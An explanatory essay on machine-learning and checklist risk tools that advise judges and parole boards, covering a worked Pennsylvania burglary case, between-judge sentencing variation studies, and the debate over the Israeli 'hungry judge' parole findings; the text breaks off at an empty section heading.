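# Machine-learning advice in sentencing and parole, and the judge's authority to decide

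## What does it mean for an algorithm to advise a judge?

At sentencing, a judge sets the penalty for someone who has pleaded guilty or been convicted at trial. The penalty may be a fine, probation (supervision in the community) or a prison term. Parole comes later, when a parole board, usually separate from the court, decides whether a prisoner may leave before the end of the term and serve the rest under supervision. Both decisions start from a file of facts about the offence and the offender. For about a century, officials have run some of those facts through statistical tools and given the results to the people who decide.

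An algorithm's result is *advice*, whether it is a score, a range or a recommended sentence. The judge or board sees it but keeps the *decision authority*, the legal power to impose the sentence or grant parole. A decision that departs from the advice is an *override*.

### What a judge and a parole board decide

Statutes usually list the purposes a sentence may serve. Under the *Sentencing Act 2020*, as first passed, courts in England and Wales had to consider five: punishment, reducing crime (including by deterrence), rehabilitation, protecting the public, and reparation to the victim. Punishment here means *desert*, the idea that the penalty should match the wrong already done. Deterrence means discouraging the offender or others from similar crimes. The Australian state of Victoria also includes denunciation, the court's public condemnation of the act, according to the Sentencing Advisory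 Council's *Sentencing Purposes*.

These purposes often point to different sentences. A bookkeeper of sixty who emptied a charity's account may deserve years in prison but pose almost no danger once she has lost her job, while a nineteen-year-old who steals phones may deserve only a few weeks and be close to certain to steal again. In *Veen v The Queen (No 2)*, a 1988 judgment quoted in a paper by Public Defenders NSW, four judges of the High Court of Australia called sentencing "not a purely logical exercise" because of the unavoidable difficulty of weighing one purpose against another. A forecast of reoffending can help a judge consider public protection and perhaps rehabilitation, but it has no direct bearing on desert, which concerns an act already finished, or on whether the sentence will deter others.

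A parole board often has to answer a narrower question, one closer to a forecast. In California, a panel must grant parole unless the prisoner currently poses an unreasonable risk of danger to society, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Release standards and guidelines for discretionary parole systems, 2025* (2025). But boards also consider factors other than risk. The Pennsylvania Parole Board's *Matters Considered in Parole Review* includes the nature of the crime, the views of the trial judge and the prosecutor, and the testimony of the victim's family.

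The law narrows the judge's choice in advance. A legislature sets a maximum sentence for each grade of offence and sometimes a mandatory minimum. It can also steer the choice between prison and the community. Since 22 March 2026, courts in England and Wales have worked under a presumption that they will suspend prison terms of twelve months or less, so the offender stays out of prison if he keeps to the conditions (Sentencing Council, 2026). The barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row note in *Sentencing after the Sentencing Act 2026* that, with a few exceptions, a court may send the offender to prison at once only in "exceptional circumstances" that concern the offence or the offender. Guidelines recommend a range within these legal limits, and in some systems the judge may depart from that range.

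### One burglary, from the file to the sentence

Pennsylvania has guidelines for both sentencing and parole, so an invented case there can illustrate both. Cole, who is twenty-six, breaks into an empty house on a weekday afternoon, takes a laptop and some jewellery, and pleads guilty. He has one other conviction, from last year, for stealing goods worth $3,000.

The Pennsylvania Code's *Sentencing Guidelines, 8th Edition* (2023) gives every offence short of murder a gravity score between 1 and 30. Burglary of a home with nobody in it scores 10; it would score at least 13 with somebody at home. Cole's earlier theft puts him in the middle of five prior-record categories. The score and the category together determine a recommended minimum sentence. Each combination has a standard range for normal circumstances, an aggravated range above it and a mitigated range below, according to the Pennsylvania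 Commission on Sentencing's *Guidelines and Statutes*. The commission's software puts the recommendation on a form, which the judge must consider before passing sentence. She may depart from the recommendation. She must give reasons in open court for any sentence, and must also report them to the commission if the sentence is outside the standard range.

The guideline range is a policy that the commission adopted under a statute. It does not predict anything. The people who decide Cole's case could receive predictions at four points.

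A **pre-sentence report** is an account of the offender's background that a judge can order before sentencing. In England and Wales, it may include a reoffending score from a tool called OASys. Pennsylvania uses a prediction one step earlier, to prompt the judge to ask for more information. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* dates the state's instrument to July 2020. If Cole's score is unusually low or high, the judge's form carries the note "Additional Information Recommended". Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation-general*, the form does not show which. The judge learns that Cole is not typical, but she has to order a report to find out whether he looks safer or more dangerous than most. The commission's 2018 proposal in the Pennsylvania Bulletin stated that the assessment does not recommend a sentence.

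During the hearing, a program could show the judge, on a screen on the bench, what other judges imposed in similar cases or how likely Cole is to offend again. A web application already produces the guideline form, so this would need little new technology.

Suppose the judge imposes a minimum of thirty months and a maximum of six years. According to the Pennsylvania Parole Board's *Parole 101*, the minimum is only the date on which Cole becomes eligible for parole. Before his interview, staff score him on the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a checklist of 54 questions about matters such as past arrests, jobs, friends and drinking. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Parole Guidelines* (2022), a score of 27 makes him medium risk. He also gets a preparedness score out of 11, with seven points based on prison records, such as a point for a year without misconduct. The other four depend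 on the interviewers' view of his motivation, his insight, whether he accepts responsibility, and whether his release plans look stable.

Cole scores 8, which is medium preparedness. For a non-violent offender, medium risk and medium preparedness give the recommendation "Grant". A score of 7 would give "Refuse", so one interviewer's doubt about his insight could change the recommendation. For a violent offender, the same two medium ratings give "Refuse". A prisoner with high preparedness gets "Grant" in both tables, even at high risk.

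After the judge sentences Cole, the court sends the completed sentencing form to the commission within thirty days. A program could then compare his sentence with similar ones and, if it stands out, flag it to the judge or a senior colleague. This advice comes too late to affect that ruling, but a judge who expects the comparison may already have the usual sentence in mind when deciding.

### Past decisions and future conduct

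If a program shows the judge a number, the meaning of that number depends on the records used to build the program.

A *decision model* is trained on past rulings and predicts what judges or a parole board would decide in a given case. In a simplified example from *AI be the judge* (Freiberger, 2024), armed robbery has always brought ten years in the training records, so the model suggests ten years for the next armed robber. A *risk model* is trained on what happened after release and predicts rearrest, reconviction or, in bail cases, failure to appear in court.

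In an invented example, a decision model might show that the median minimum term in 400 cases like Cole's was fourteen months. A risk model might show that 160 of 400 people with records like his were rearrested within three years, a risk of 40%. The first figure measures the sentences judges gave and the second measures rearrests among people whom judges and boards released, so neither can be calculated from the other. The bookkeeper in the earlier example would get a long predicted sentence and a tiny predicted risk.

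The two models also go wrong in different ways. Researchers test a decision model by comparing its output with the rulings judges later make, so a model can match them perfectly and still repeat a mistake that all the judges make. They test a risk model by comparing its predictions with later police and court records. Even a perfect risk model would not settle how many months in prison a 40% risk justifies, if any. The 40% also describes a group. The National Institute of Corrections, a US federal agency, points out that findings from risk tools apply to groups of people with the same characteristics, while parole boards have to decide about individuals.

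### What the machine has and what the judge has

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithmic advice in criminal courts, gives a compact notation for this.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Cole's case |
|---|---|---|
| X | facts on record, available to the machine and the human | age, the charge, last year's theft |
| U | relevant facts that only the human sees | remorse at the hearing |
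| ε | noise: irrelevant or barely informative influences on the human | the judge's tiredness |
| Y | what the person goes on to do | a new arrest, or none |
| Ŷₘ = f(X) | the machine's prediction of Y | 40% |
| Ŷₕ = g(X, U, ε) | the human's own prediction of Y | "he'll probably be back" |
| D | the human's decision | thirty months to six years |

Risk models and decision models both make predictions from the information X. Developers fit a risk model, f, to past values of Y and a decision model, g, to past values of D.

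The case for human judgement rests largely on U and the case for machine advice largely on ε, but the two can be hard to tell apart in a courtroom. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put remorse under U and demeanour under ε, yet a judge mostly reads remorse from demeanour. When Cole looks at the floor, the judge has to decide whether she has learned something about him. What counts as X can also change. Pennsylvania's parole interviewers turn their impressions of a prisoner's insight into points, which adds part of U to the record, along with any noise in those impressions.

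The notation also separates three questions that people often confuse: how close the machine's prediction comes to Y, whether it comes closer than the human's, and how the human's decision with the advice differs from the one she would have made alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A tool may predict fairly well and still not beat judges, or it may predict better than they do and change nothing because they disregard it. D is also more than a prediction, since a judge who agrees with the machine about Cole's risk may still add months for deterrence or desert.

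### Checklists and machine learning

Parole boards in the United States have used risk assessments since the 1920s, as Berk (2016) notes in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, citing a 1928 work by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess counted the favourable factors in a prisoner's record and looked up how often earlier parolees with the same count had broken parole.

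Most tools in use today are recognisable descendants of that table. Someone answers a fixed set of questions, each answer carries points, and the total falls into a band such as low, medium or high. The LSI-R, which dates from the 1990s, works this way. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for bail decisions, uses nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights with a standard statistical method, then rounded them to whole numbers for easy scoring. Even COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, seems to be close to a weighted sum, although its maker publishes little about it. OASys, in use since the late 1990s, has instructions that a human could follow by hand, according to Freiberger.

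In machine learning, a program tries many versions of f on past cases and keeps the one with the smallest prediction error. The analyst does not settle the form of f beforehand, and the chosen version may combine the facts in ways that nobody would write on a paper form. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one such system in use in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Berk traces the parole board's algorithm to a review that the state's governor called for after parolees killed two police officers in 2008. Federal money later paid for new forecasting tools. Researchers began work on prison data in 2010 and tried several methods. The best was a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each partly at random, and combines their votes. The board received one of three forecasts for each prisoner: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for a non-violent crime, or no arrest. It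 also received a rating of the forecast's reliability as low, medium or high, based on how consistently the algorithm made the same forecast for that prisoner.

Pennsylvania's parole system has used machine learning alongside a checklist, the LSI-R. The Department of Corrections' *DOC Parolee Homicides Review* (2019) reported that field staff doubted the LSI-R was adequate. It described a Violence Forecast Model, which the parole board used in its deliberations, as better suited to predicting violence. Yet the parole guidelines that took effect in January 2023 still base their risk category on the LSI-R. Most of what researchers know about how judges and boards respond to algorithmic advice comes from studies of checklists.

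### Formal and effective authority

At every stage of Cole's case, the human decision-makers have *formal* authority, meaning that they may depart from the advice. The judge may sentence outside the guideline range. The board must consider the parole table but may decide against it, and the Pennsylvania Parole Board describes its own scoring form as a guide that does not bind it. Decision-makers have *effective* authority only if they can and do judge the case independently. A board member with a long list of interviews who reads "Refuse" and signs has only formal authority.

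The paperwork gently encourages agreement with the advice. Pennsylvania's board has to give reasons for every decision, but when it departs from the table it must also record why, so agreeing takes less writing. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence points against it *automation bias*. A judge may also make the opposite mistake and distrust the tool on principle, which preserves her independence but gives her no benefit from the advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read the evidence as showing that effects on actual decisions have so far been modest at most.

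Advice is worth having only if it changes some decisions, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether the decision-maker was persuaded by the advice or just deferred to it. If the board paroles Cole, as the table recommended, its members may have argued over the file for half an hour and reached the same answer on their own, or they may have read only one word on a form. If they refuse him, they may have been tired, or they may have noticed something in the interview that no checklist covers.

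## How much does a sentence depend on the judge?

The judge in Cole's case gave him a minimum of thirty months. The case might have gone to another judge, who might have read the same file and chosen eighteen months, or probation. *Between-judge variation* is the difference in outcomes that arises because different judges decide similar cases differently. Much of the argument for machine advice rests on the hope of reducing this variation.

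Researchers cannot tell from ordinary court records how much a sentence depends on the judge. If one judge's sentences average four years and another's average two, the first may have had more serious cases. To avoid this problem, researchers can give many judges the same file, or study a court that assigns cases at random, where every judge should end up with a similar mix.

### The same file on fifty desks

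For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), fifty federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont chose hypothetical sentences for the same defendants in the spring of 1974. Each judge received about five pre-sentence reports a week for six weeks. The first twenty reports came from real cases, with names and other identifying details changed, and the organisers chose them to resemble the courts' usual cases.

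In an extortion case, the most lenient judge gave three years in prison and the most severe gave twenty, plus a $65,000 fine. The other judges also disagreed widely. Of the 45 sentences that the researchers could rank, twelve were for fifteen years or more and twelve were for eight years or less. In a postal embezzlement case, the sentences ranged from a year in prison to a year on probation. In sixteen of the twenty cases, the judges disagreed about whether the person should go to prison at all, and they still disagreed in twelve after the researchers set aside the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each.

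Parole would have reduced some of this variation between judges. The extortionist's sentence ranged from three to twenty years, but the time before he could first be paroled had a much narrower range, from one year to six years and eight months. Parole does not reduce the difference between judges who choose prison and judges who choose probation.

Because all the judges read the same case descriptions, differences between cases cannot explain the differences between their sentences. But the defendants were hypothetical, and Partridge and Eldridge suspected that judges took less care over them, which might have exaggerated the spread. They looked again at eight familiar kinds of case, using only judges with more than five years on the federal bench, and found much the same disagreement. They also pointed to a bias in the other direction, since the experiment removed the variation that arises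 in real courts when different probation officers write up similar facts differently.

Five years later, interviewers visited 264 federal judges across the country and asked them to sentence sixteen invented offenders. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, analysed the answers of 208 of them. Each case included only seven facts, among them the crime (bank robbery or fraud), the offender's age and record, and whether he had led or followed. The researchers varied these facts systematically so they could divide the variation in sentences by source.

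| What the judge chose | Facts of the case | Judge's general tendency | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison or not | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

Most of the last column comes from judges reacting differently to the same fact. For prison terms, such reactions made up about 23 of the 34 points, and half of those 23 came from disagreement over how bank robbery compares with fraud. A small part of the column comes from facts whose effect depends on other facts, as when a guilty plea helps an accomplice but not a ringleader.

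These percentages describe sixteen deliberately extreme cases. An offender had either no record or a record of twelve arrests and four convictions, and the sum involved was either under $1,000 or over $100,000. If the cases had been sixteen similar bank robberies, the share due to the case would have been smaller and the share due to the judges larger, even if the judges' views had stayed the same. Clancy and colleagues treated the figures as a rough indication of disagreement, not as a measure of disparity in real courts.

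### Three judges, three cases

Partridge and Eldridge found that almost every judge in their experiment was relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others. Very few were consistently harsh or consistently lenient.

The book *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the lawyer Cass Sunstein, offers a way to keep these things apart. By *noise* they mean unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree. They divide it into three parts:

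- **Level noise** is the difference in overall severity between judges.
- **Stable pattern noise** is a judge's own lasting reaction to particular kinds of case, beyond her general severity.
- **Occasion noise** is the difference between what a judge decides today and what she would decide about the same case on another day.

The first two are between-judge variation. The third is *within-judge variation*.

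Suppose three judges each sentence the same three case files twice, some months apart, without remembering their first sentences. The table gives each judge's average sentence for each file in months, with the two sentences in brackets.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 12 (8, 16) | 6 (10, 2) | 18 (14, 22) | 12 |
| Fraud | 12 (16, 8) | 24 (20, 28) | 36 (40, 32) | 24 |
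| Robbery | 30 (26, 34) | 42 (46, 38) | 36 (32, 40) | 36 |
| Judge's average | 18 | 24 | 30 | 24 |

Level noise measures how much the judges differ in overall severity. Judge A's sentences average six months below the group average, Judge B's match it, and Judge C's average six months above it. Squaring those gaps gives 36, 0 and 36, and their average, 24 squared months, is the level noise.

Judge A gave 12 months for fraud. The average for that case is 24 and she is generally six months lenient, so we would expect 18. She is therefore softer on fraud than her general leniency explains. For burglary we would expect 6 months and she gave 12, so she is tougher on burglary than she usually is. Six of the nine sentences differ from the expected figure by six months, and three match it. The average squared difference is again 24, which is the pattern noise.

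Finally, every single sentence lies four months from that judge's own average for the file. Four squared is 16, the occasion noise. The parts add up as squares:

24 + 24 + 16 = 64

The square root of 64 is 8, so a typical sentence in this courthouse lies about eight months from the average for its case.

Suppose a chief judge noticed the bottom row and told Judge A to add six months to every sentence and Judge C to take six months off. The total would fall from 64 to 40 and the typical distance would fall from eight months to a little over six, so most of the variation would remain. Judge A's burglar, who had been getting the average sentence, would now serve six months more than the average.

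The example also shows a gap in both experiments. Because each judge saw each file only once, the results can't distinguish a judge's lasting dislike of fraud from the effect of a bad afternoon on the day she read the fraud file. The "Combinations" column therefore includes any occasion noise from the 1979 interviews.

### When chance picks the judge

Many US federal courts assign criminal cases to judges at random. Over a few hundred cases, each judge should receive about the same share of serious crimes, long criminal records and sympathetic defendants, and the cases should be similar even in ways that no database captures. A lasting gap between two judges' average sentences then has to come from the judges or from how lawyers behave in front of them. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback use this random assignment as a natural experiment to test whether sentencing guidelines work.

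The method uses real sentences, unlike the paper exercises. But it compares only averages, so in the example above it would show just the bottom row (18, 24 and 30). Suppose one judge is hard on fraud and soft on robbery, and another is the reverse. If their averages are the same, they look identical, even though they would disagree about nearly every defendant. A random-assignment study of average sentences therefore tends to understate how much the choice of judge matters.

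The federal record suggests that rules can narrow the gap between judges. Binding sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987 and confined judges to much narrower ranges than the statutes allowed. *Noise* reports that the expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from 17% (4.9 months) in 1986 and 1987 to 11% (3.9 months) between 1988 and 1993.

In 2005 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that the federal sentencing guidelines were advisory. In *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), the legal scholar Crystal Yang examined the sentences of almost 400,000 defendants and concluded that the differences between judges had doubled since the ruling. When the guidelines were binding, a relatively harsh judge gave sentences 2.8 months longer than an average judge would have. In *Intra-City Differences in Federal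 Sentencing Practices* (2019), the United States Sentencing Commission compared judges within thirty cities from 2005 to 2017 and also found that, in most of them, the sentence had come to depend more on which judge got the case.

Some of the variation between judges may come from prosecutors. Yang found that prosecutors appeared to choose whether to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences partly according to who the judge was. Cases that start out alike may therefore differ by the time the judge sentences anyone.

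### Which commissioner hears the case

Parole decisions also vary with who presides, though it is less certain that cases were assigned by chance. *Project Recon* (Hong, 2023) used software to extract facts from the transcripts of almost 35,000 California parole hearings between 2007 and 2019, all for prisoners serving life sentences. A commissioner presides over each hearing. Ranked from harshest to most lenient, a commissioner at the 10th percentile had granted parole in 4.76% of past hearings, compared with 34.37% at the 90th percentile.

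That sevenfold ratio exaggerates how much the outcome depends on which commissioner hears the case. California granted parole more often over time, so a commissioner who served only in 2007 and 2008 would look harsher than an equally lenient one appointed in 2015. After adjusting for the year, the psychologist's risk rating, the crime and other facts in the transcript, Hong found that a prisoner with the more generous commissioner had about 2.8 times the odds of release.

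Hong then ran another test, which assumed that prisoners were assigned to commissioners more or less by chance within each prison and year. A computer reshuffled the hearings within those groups 10,000 times to show how much grant rates would vary if the commissioner made no difference. Fourteen of the 52 commissioners had grant rates outside the range expected by chance, and the test was strict enough that even one false alarm was unlikely. The other 38 may also differ from one another, by amounts too small for this test to detect.

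### Twenty-one bail magistrates in Houston

None of these studies shows what rule a given judge follows. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by examining 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In each case the magistrate chose between a personal bond, which releases someone on a promise to return to court, and a secured bond, which requires money first. These decisions concern people awaiting trial on less serious charges and are not sentences, but they are numerous and the county publishes unusually good data on them.

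For each magistrate, the researchers fitted decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, earlier warrants and pending charges. Several different trees often fit the same magistrate about equally well, so the researchers collected every small tree that fit nearly as well as the best one and looked for decisions that all the trees predicted incorrectly. These decisions made up about 18% of cases overall, and between 2% and 33% for individual magistrates.

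They then read the paperwork for 100 of these unexplained cases and found an explanation missing from the data in every one. Some forms contained mistakes, including one with boxes ticked for two incompatible kinds of bond. In other cases, the magistrate knew about charges or custody outside the county. In the rest, the decision depended on details of the incident. For example, a man who had threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle got a personal bond, while a man who had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child did not, although both faced the same grade of family-assault charge.

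This is good evidence that court data miss things magistrates care about, but weaker evidence that those things drove all the odd decisions. Someone who reads a file looking for a reason will usually find one. Manchanda and colleagues describe no similar check of the cases the trees predicted correctly, and those forms might contain just as many details missing from the court data.

After removing the unexplained cases, the researchers fitted a new tree to each magistrate that reached every decision in at most five questions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. That figure makes the trees look more accurate than they are, since the researchers had removed the cases that trees could not handle. For one magistrate, the best tree matched 66% of decisions before the removal and about 92% afterwards, although the researchers also allowed the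 later tree to be somewhat more complicated. Still, a few recorded facts are enough to reproduce much of what most of these magistrates decide.

Age mattered for all 21 magistrates and the number of earlier warrants for 19, but the other facts that mattered differed from one magistrate to the next. In cases where the defendant was 24 or younger, the decision trees for one pair of magistrates gave opposite results 94% of the time.

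To measure consistency directly, Manchanda and colleagues compared the outcome of a case with the outcomes of two similar cases, one before the same magistrate and one before a different magistrate. The same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time. Different magistrates did so about 55% of the time, which the researchers call close to random guessing.

A coin toss is a doubtful benchmark here because the magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases in the full data. Two people who ignored the files and refused at that rate would agree 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175² ≈ 0.71). Compared with 71%, 76% looks only modestly consistent and 55% looks strangely low. The paper does not explain this discrepancy, which may come from how the researchers sampled the comparisons. The gap between 76% and 55% is safer to rely on than either number alone, because both come from the same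 sets of cases.

Differences between the magistrates may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers trained a program to guess the magistrate from the facts of the case, it was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance. So the magistrates received slightly different mixes of cases, and two magistrates' cases that look similar in the data may have differed in ways the data don't include.

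Lasting personal patterns do appear elsewhere. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) compares models of thirteen individual French appeal judges in child custody disputes with one general model trained on many judges. The best single-judge model scored 92.85% on a standard accuracy measure, against 82.63% for the general model, which was trained on at least twenty times as many rulings. French law forbids profiling judges by name, so Zambrano replaced each name with a word from the dictionary.

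### When is a difference a mistake?

It is a short step from "judges differ" to "judges err", and the evidence supports it only in part.

One objection is that the cases were not alike. This has some force against studies that match cases on recorded facts, as the two Houston assaults show. Büschken, Donnelly and colleagues, in *On the role of parole candidates' language in parole board hearings*, also found that recorded facts could mislead. In Nevada and Kentucky, a conviction for a sex crime seemed to count heavily against parole, but its apparent weight shrank a great deal once they added measures of what prisoners had said at the hearing, such as whether they expressed remorse or dodged questions. The roles of race and age changed too. Hartley and Tillyer, in *Inter-district variation and disparities in federal sentencing outcomes*, traced most of the differences between federal districts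 to defendants' criminal histories and the way courts processed their cases.

But the objection fails for the 1974 experiment, because judges who had read the same pages gave the extortionist sentences as different as three years and twenty years. It is also weak when cases are assigned to judges at random, because that spreads the unrecorded facts evenly among the judges, along with the recorded ones.

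A better defence of the judges is that they disagree about what punishment is for. Clancy and colleagues asked them to name their main goal in some of the sixteen cases. One offender, a young man with no criminal record, had pleaded guilty after acting as an accomplice in a bank robbery in which someone was badly hurt. Of the judges who answered, 39% wanted above all to deter other people, 25% to rehabilitate him, and 18% to deter him from reoffending, while the rest chose retribution or keeping him locked up. In most of the cases, no goal had majority support. Two judges with different goals may both be following the law, and nobody can call either sentence a mistake without first deciding which goal should take priority.

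That answers the charge of error better than it answers the complaint of unfairness, because the young man did not choose his judge's philosophy. Partridge and Eldridge defined disparity as a departure from the principle that a sentence should not depend on which judge the defendant gets. Their definition does not mention error, so two different sentences for the same person count as disparity even if both are defensible.

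A consistent pattern in a judge's decisions does not always reflect a philosophy. For 12 of the 21 magistrates in the Houston study, whether the defendant was Black was among the fifteen most useful facts for predicting their decisions. This does not prove that any of them acted on race, because race is correlated with other things missing from the data. But a magistrate who did act on race could do so consistently, and no measure of consistency would detect it.

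Occasion noise is the hardest part to defend. If the same judge, with the same facts and the same view of punishment, gives a burglar eight months in March and sixteen in September, neither missing evidence nor principle explains the difference, unless she learned something about burglary in between. It is also the part these studies measure worst. In the experiments, each judge sentenced each file only once, and Houston's 76% mixes changes of mood with differences between cases that were only roughly alike. Because judges remember their cases, researchers have mostly looked for occasion noise indirectly, by checking whether sentences vary with things that change from hour to hour and should have nothing to do with the defendant.

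## Do judges decide differently at different times of day?

An *extraneous factor* is a circumstance that should not affect a ruling, such as the hour, the weather or the outcome of the preceding case. If a court records the time of each hearing, researchers can check whether similar cases were decided differently at ten o'clock and at noon. Most disputes in this research are about whether the cases really were similar.

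### The hungry judges

The most famous result comes from parole hearings in Israel. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that judges granted about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a break for food, the rate jumped back to about 65%.

The eight judges had more than twenty years' experience on average. They presided over two parole boards that handled around 40% of the country's parole requests, and each judge was advised by a criminologist and a social worker who sat on the board. The researchers obtained all 1,112 rulings from fifty days spread over ten months. Roughly four in five were on parole requests, and the rest were on smaller matters, such as removing a tracking device or moving to another prison.

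A judge decided about 23 cases a day and spent six minutes on a typical one. Two meals split the day into three sessions. The first meal, a sandwich and fruit, started around ten and lasted 38 minutes on average. Lunch started between 12:46 and 2:10 and lasted just under an hour. The judge chose when to take each meal.

Danziger and colleagues counted both refusals and postponements as "unfavourable" rulings because both left the prisoner where he was. The judges granted about 36% of requests, refused about 33% and postponed the remaining 31% for another review, usually a month or so later.

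Their analysis controlled for each judge's general leniency and for the facts in the file: the gravity of the crime, the months served, earlier prison terms, whether a rehabilitation programme was waiting, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. Prisoners heard early in a session still had an advantage over those heard later, though it was statistically significant for only six of the nine early positions (the first three in each of three sessions). All eight judges were more generous at the start of sessions than at the end.

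Judges became more likely to grant a request after they had already granted many that day. This counts against another explanation the researchers considered, that judges had a daily quota of grants and used it up early.

Danziger and colleagues' preferred explanation was mental depletion, the idea that each decision uses up some mental resource until a tired judge falls back on the easiest option, leaving things as they are. Granting a request did seem to take more work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and the written decisions were almost twice as long. When the analysis included both the number of cases decided and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. The researchers took this as a hint that making decisions tires judges, but it is weak evidence because the two measures rise together so closely. They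 did not measure the judges' mood or tiredness. Because every break included a meal, they also could not separate the effect of food from the effect of rest, so the study did not establish that hunger was the cause, as the nickname "hungry judge" implies.

The researchers showed sixteen board members three descriptions of how rulings might vary over a session. None chose the one that matched the data, and fifteen said that the order of cases made no difference. The study's supporting material partly explains why they had not noticed the pattern. The published graph covers the first 95% of the cases from each session. If it stopped at 80%, the rate would fall by about 45 percentage points instead of 65. Only a few unusually long sessions reached the positions where the rate approached zero.

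### Too large for its explanation

A fall from 65% to 5% is very large by the standards of psychology. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculated an effect of 1.96 on the scale psychologists use to compare experiments, where 0.8 counts as large. When 23 laboratories jointly tried to reproduce mental depletion with 2,142 participants, they found an effect of 0.04, which was not clearly different from zero.

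The psychologist Daniel Lakens dismissed the study on these grounds alone. He wrote that "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45" if hunger affected people this strongly (quoted in Chatziathanasiou, 2022, *Beware the Lure of Narratives*).

Judges with real caseloads may tire more than laboratory volunteers, as Glöckner concedes, but probably not fifty times more. Still, Lakens's objection weakens the fatigue explanation more than the data. The Israeli judges did grant far fewer requests late in a session. If fatigue is too weak to explain that, something else must have changed during the session, and the cases are the obvious candidate.

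### Which prisoners came last

Danziger and colleagues argued that the order of cases was effectively random because it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a separate room and could not tell how many cases the judge had heard or when the judge had eaten.

This account leaves out prisoners who had no lawyer. For *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), Weinshall-Margel and Shapard re-examined the original data, added 227 decisions from twelve more hearing days, and interviewed three lawyers, a parole judge and others involved in the hearings. They learned that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Those prisoners made up about a third of cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected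 that lawyers with several clients presented the strongest case first.

Their figures suggest that legal representation can explain only part of the drop in success rates. Even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and nobody at the end did, the rate would fall from 35% to 15%, which is less than a third of the drop in the published graph. Lawyers who put their best cases first could also have contributed, but nobody has measured by how much.

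In their reply, Danziger and colleagues added legal representation to the analysis and reported that case order and meal breaks still predicted the outcome. They also said that few lawyers had enough clients on one day for their choice of order to matter, and that the prison did not determine the order. But as Chatziathanasiou points out, they had data on the prison for only five of the fifty days. They also did not report how much the effect shrank after accounting for lawyers. The reply therefore makes it unlikely that lawyers explain the whole effect, but leaves open how much of it fatigue could explain.

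### A tireless judge with the same curve

Glöckner showed that a similar fall in favorable rulings can occur even if the judge never tires and the cases come in random order. The following example uses a hypothetical court to show how this can happen.

Suppose a judge sits for twenty minutes before each break. A refusal takes her five minutes and a grant takes ten, because a grant needs fuller reasons. Half of all prisoners deserve parole, and she decides every case correctly at any time of day. Before calling a prisoner in, she can tell roughly how long the case will take from the thickness of the file. If the case would run into the break, she stops early and hears it first when she returns.

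The first four files can come in sixteen equally likely orders of grants and refusals. Imagine sixteen mornings, one for each order.

| Place in the session | Mornings on which she hears a case in this place | Grants | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Second | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Third | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Fourth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

On four mornings the judge grants the first two cases, which fills the session. On eight mornings she grants one and refuses one, which leaves five minutes, enough for a third case only if it is a refusal. Otherwise she goes to lunch. She has time for a grant in third place only on the four mornings that open with two refusals. She reaches a fourth case only if she has refused the first three, and then only another refusal will fit.

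On five of the sixteen mornings, a prisoner who deserves parole has to wait until after the break, and his case opens the next session. On the other eleven, the next session opens with a fresh file, which has an even chance of being a grant. The second session therefore opens with a grant about 66% of the time ((5 + 5.5) / 16). The closeness to the Israeli 65% is a coincidence, but the overall pattern is similar. The rate falls to zero before the meal and jumps afterwards, although the judge's hunger leaves no prisoner in this court worse off. The pattern arises because the outcome of a case affects its place in the queue.

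Glöckner's simulation used more realistic figures: 36% of cases favourable, average durations taken from the Israeli data, and a limit of about an hour for each session. It produced a decline similar in shape and size to the real one. With fifteen minutes left, the simulated judge could start almost any case. With five minutes left, there was time for 46% of the unfavourable cases but only 12% of the favourable ones. Since favourable cases were also less common, only about 13% of the cases that fit would be grants.

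The time-management explanation requires judges to guess how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that a clerk supplied the details only when the prisoner appeared. Glöckner replies that rough cues, such as the amount of paper or the presence of a lawyer, would be enough. He also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops once a case has gone past the time limit, and the decline vanished. It returned, at about 15 points, when he dropped the last 5% of cases, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph, and let each ruling slightly resemble the one before. Time management can therefore explain most of the curve if judges could anticipate long cases, but only a small part if they could not.

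### The same parole boards, with new data

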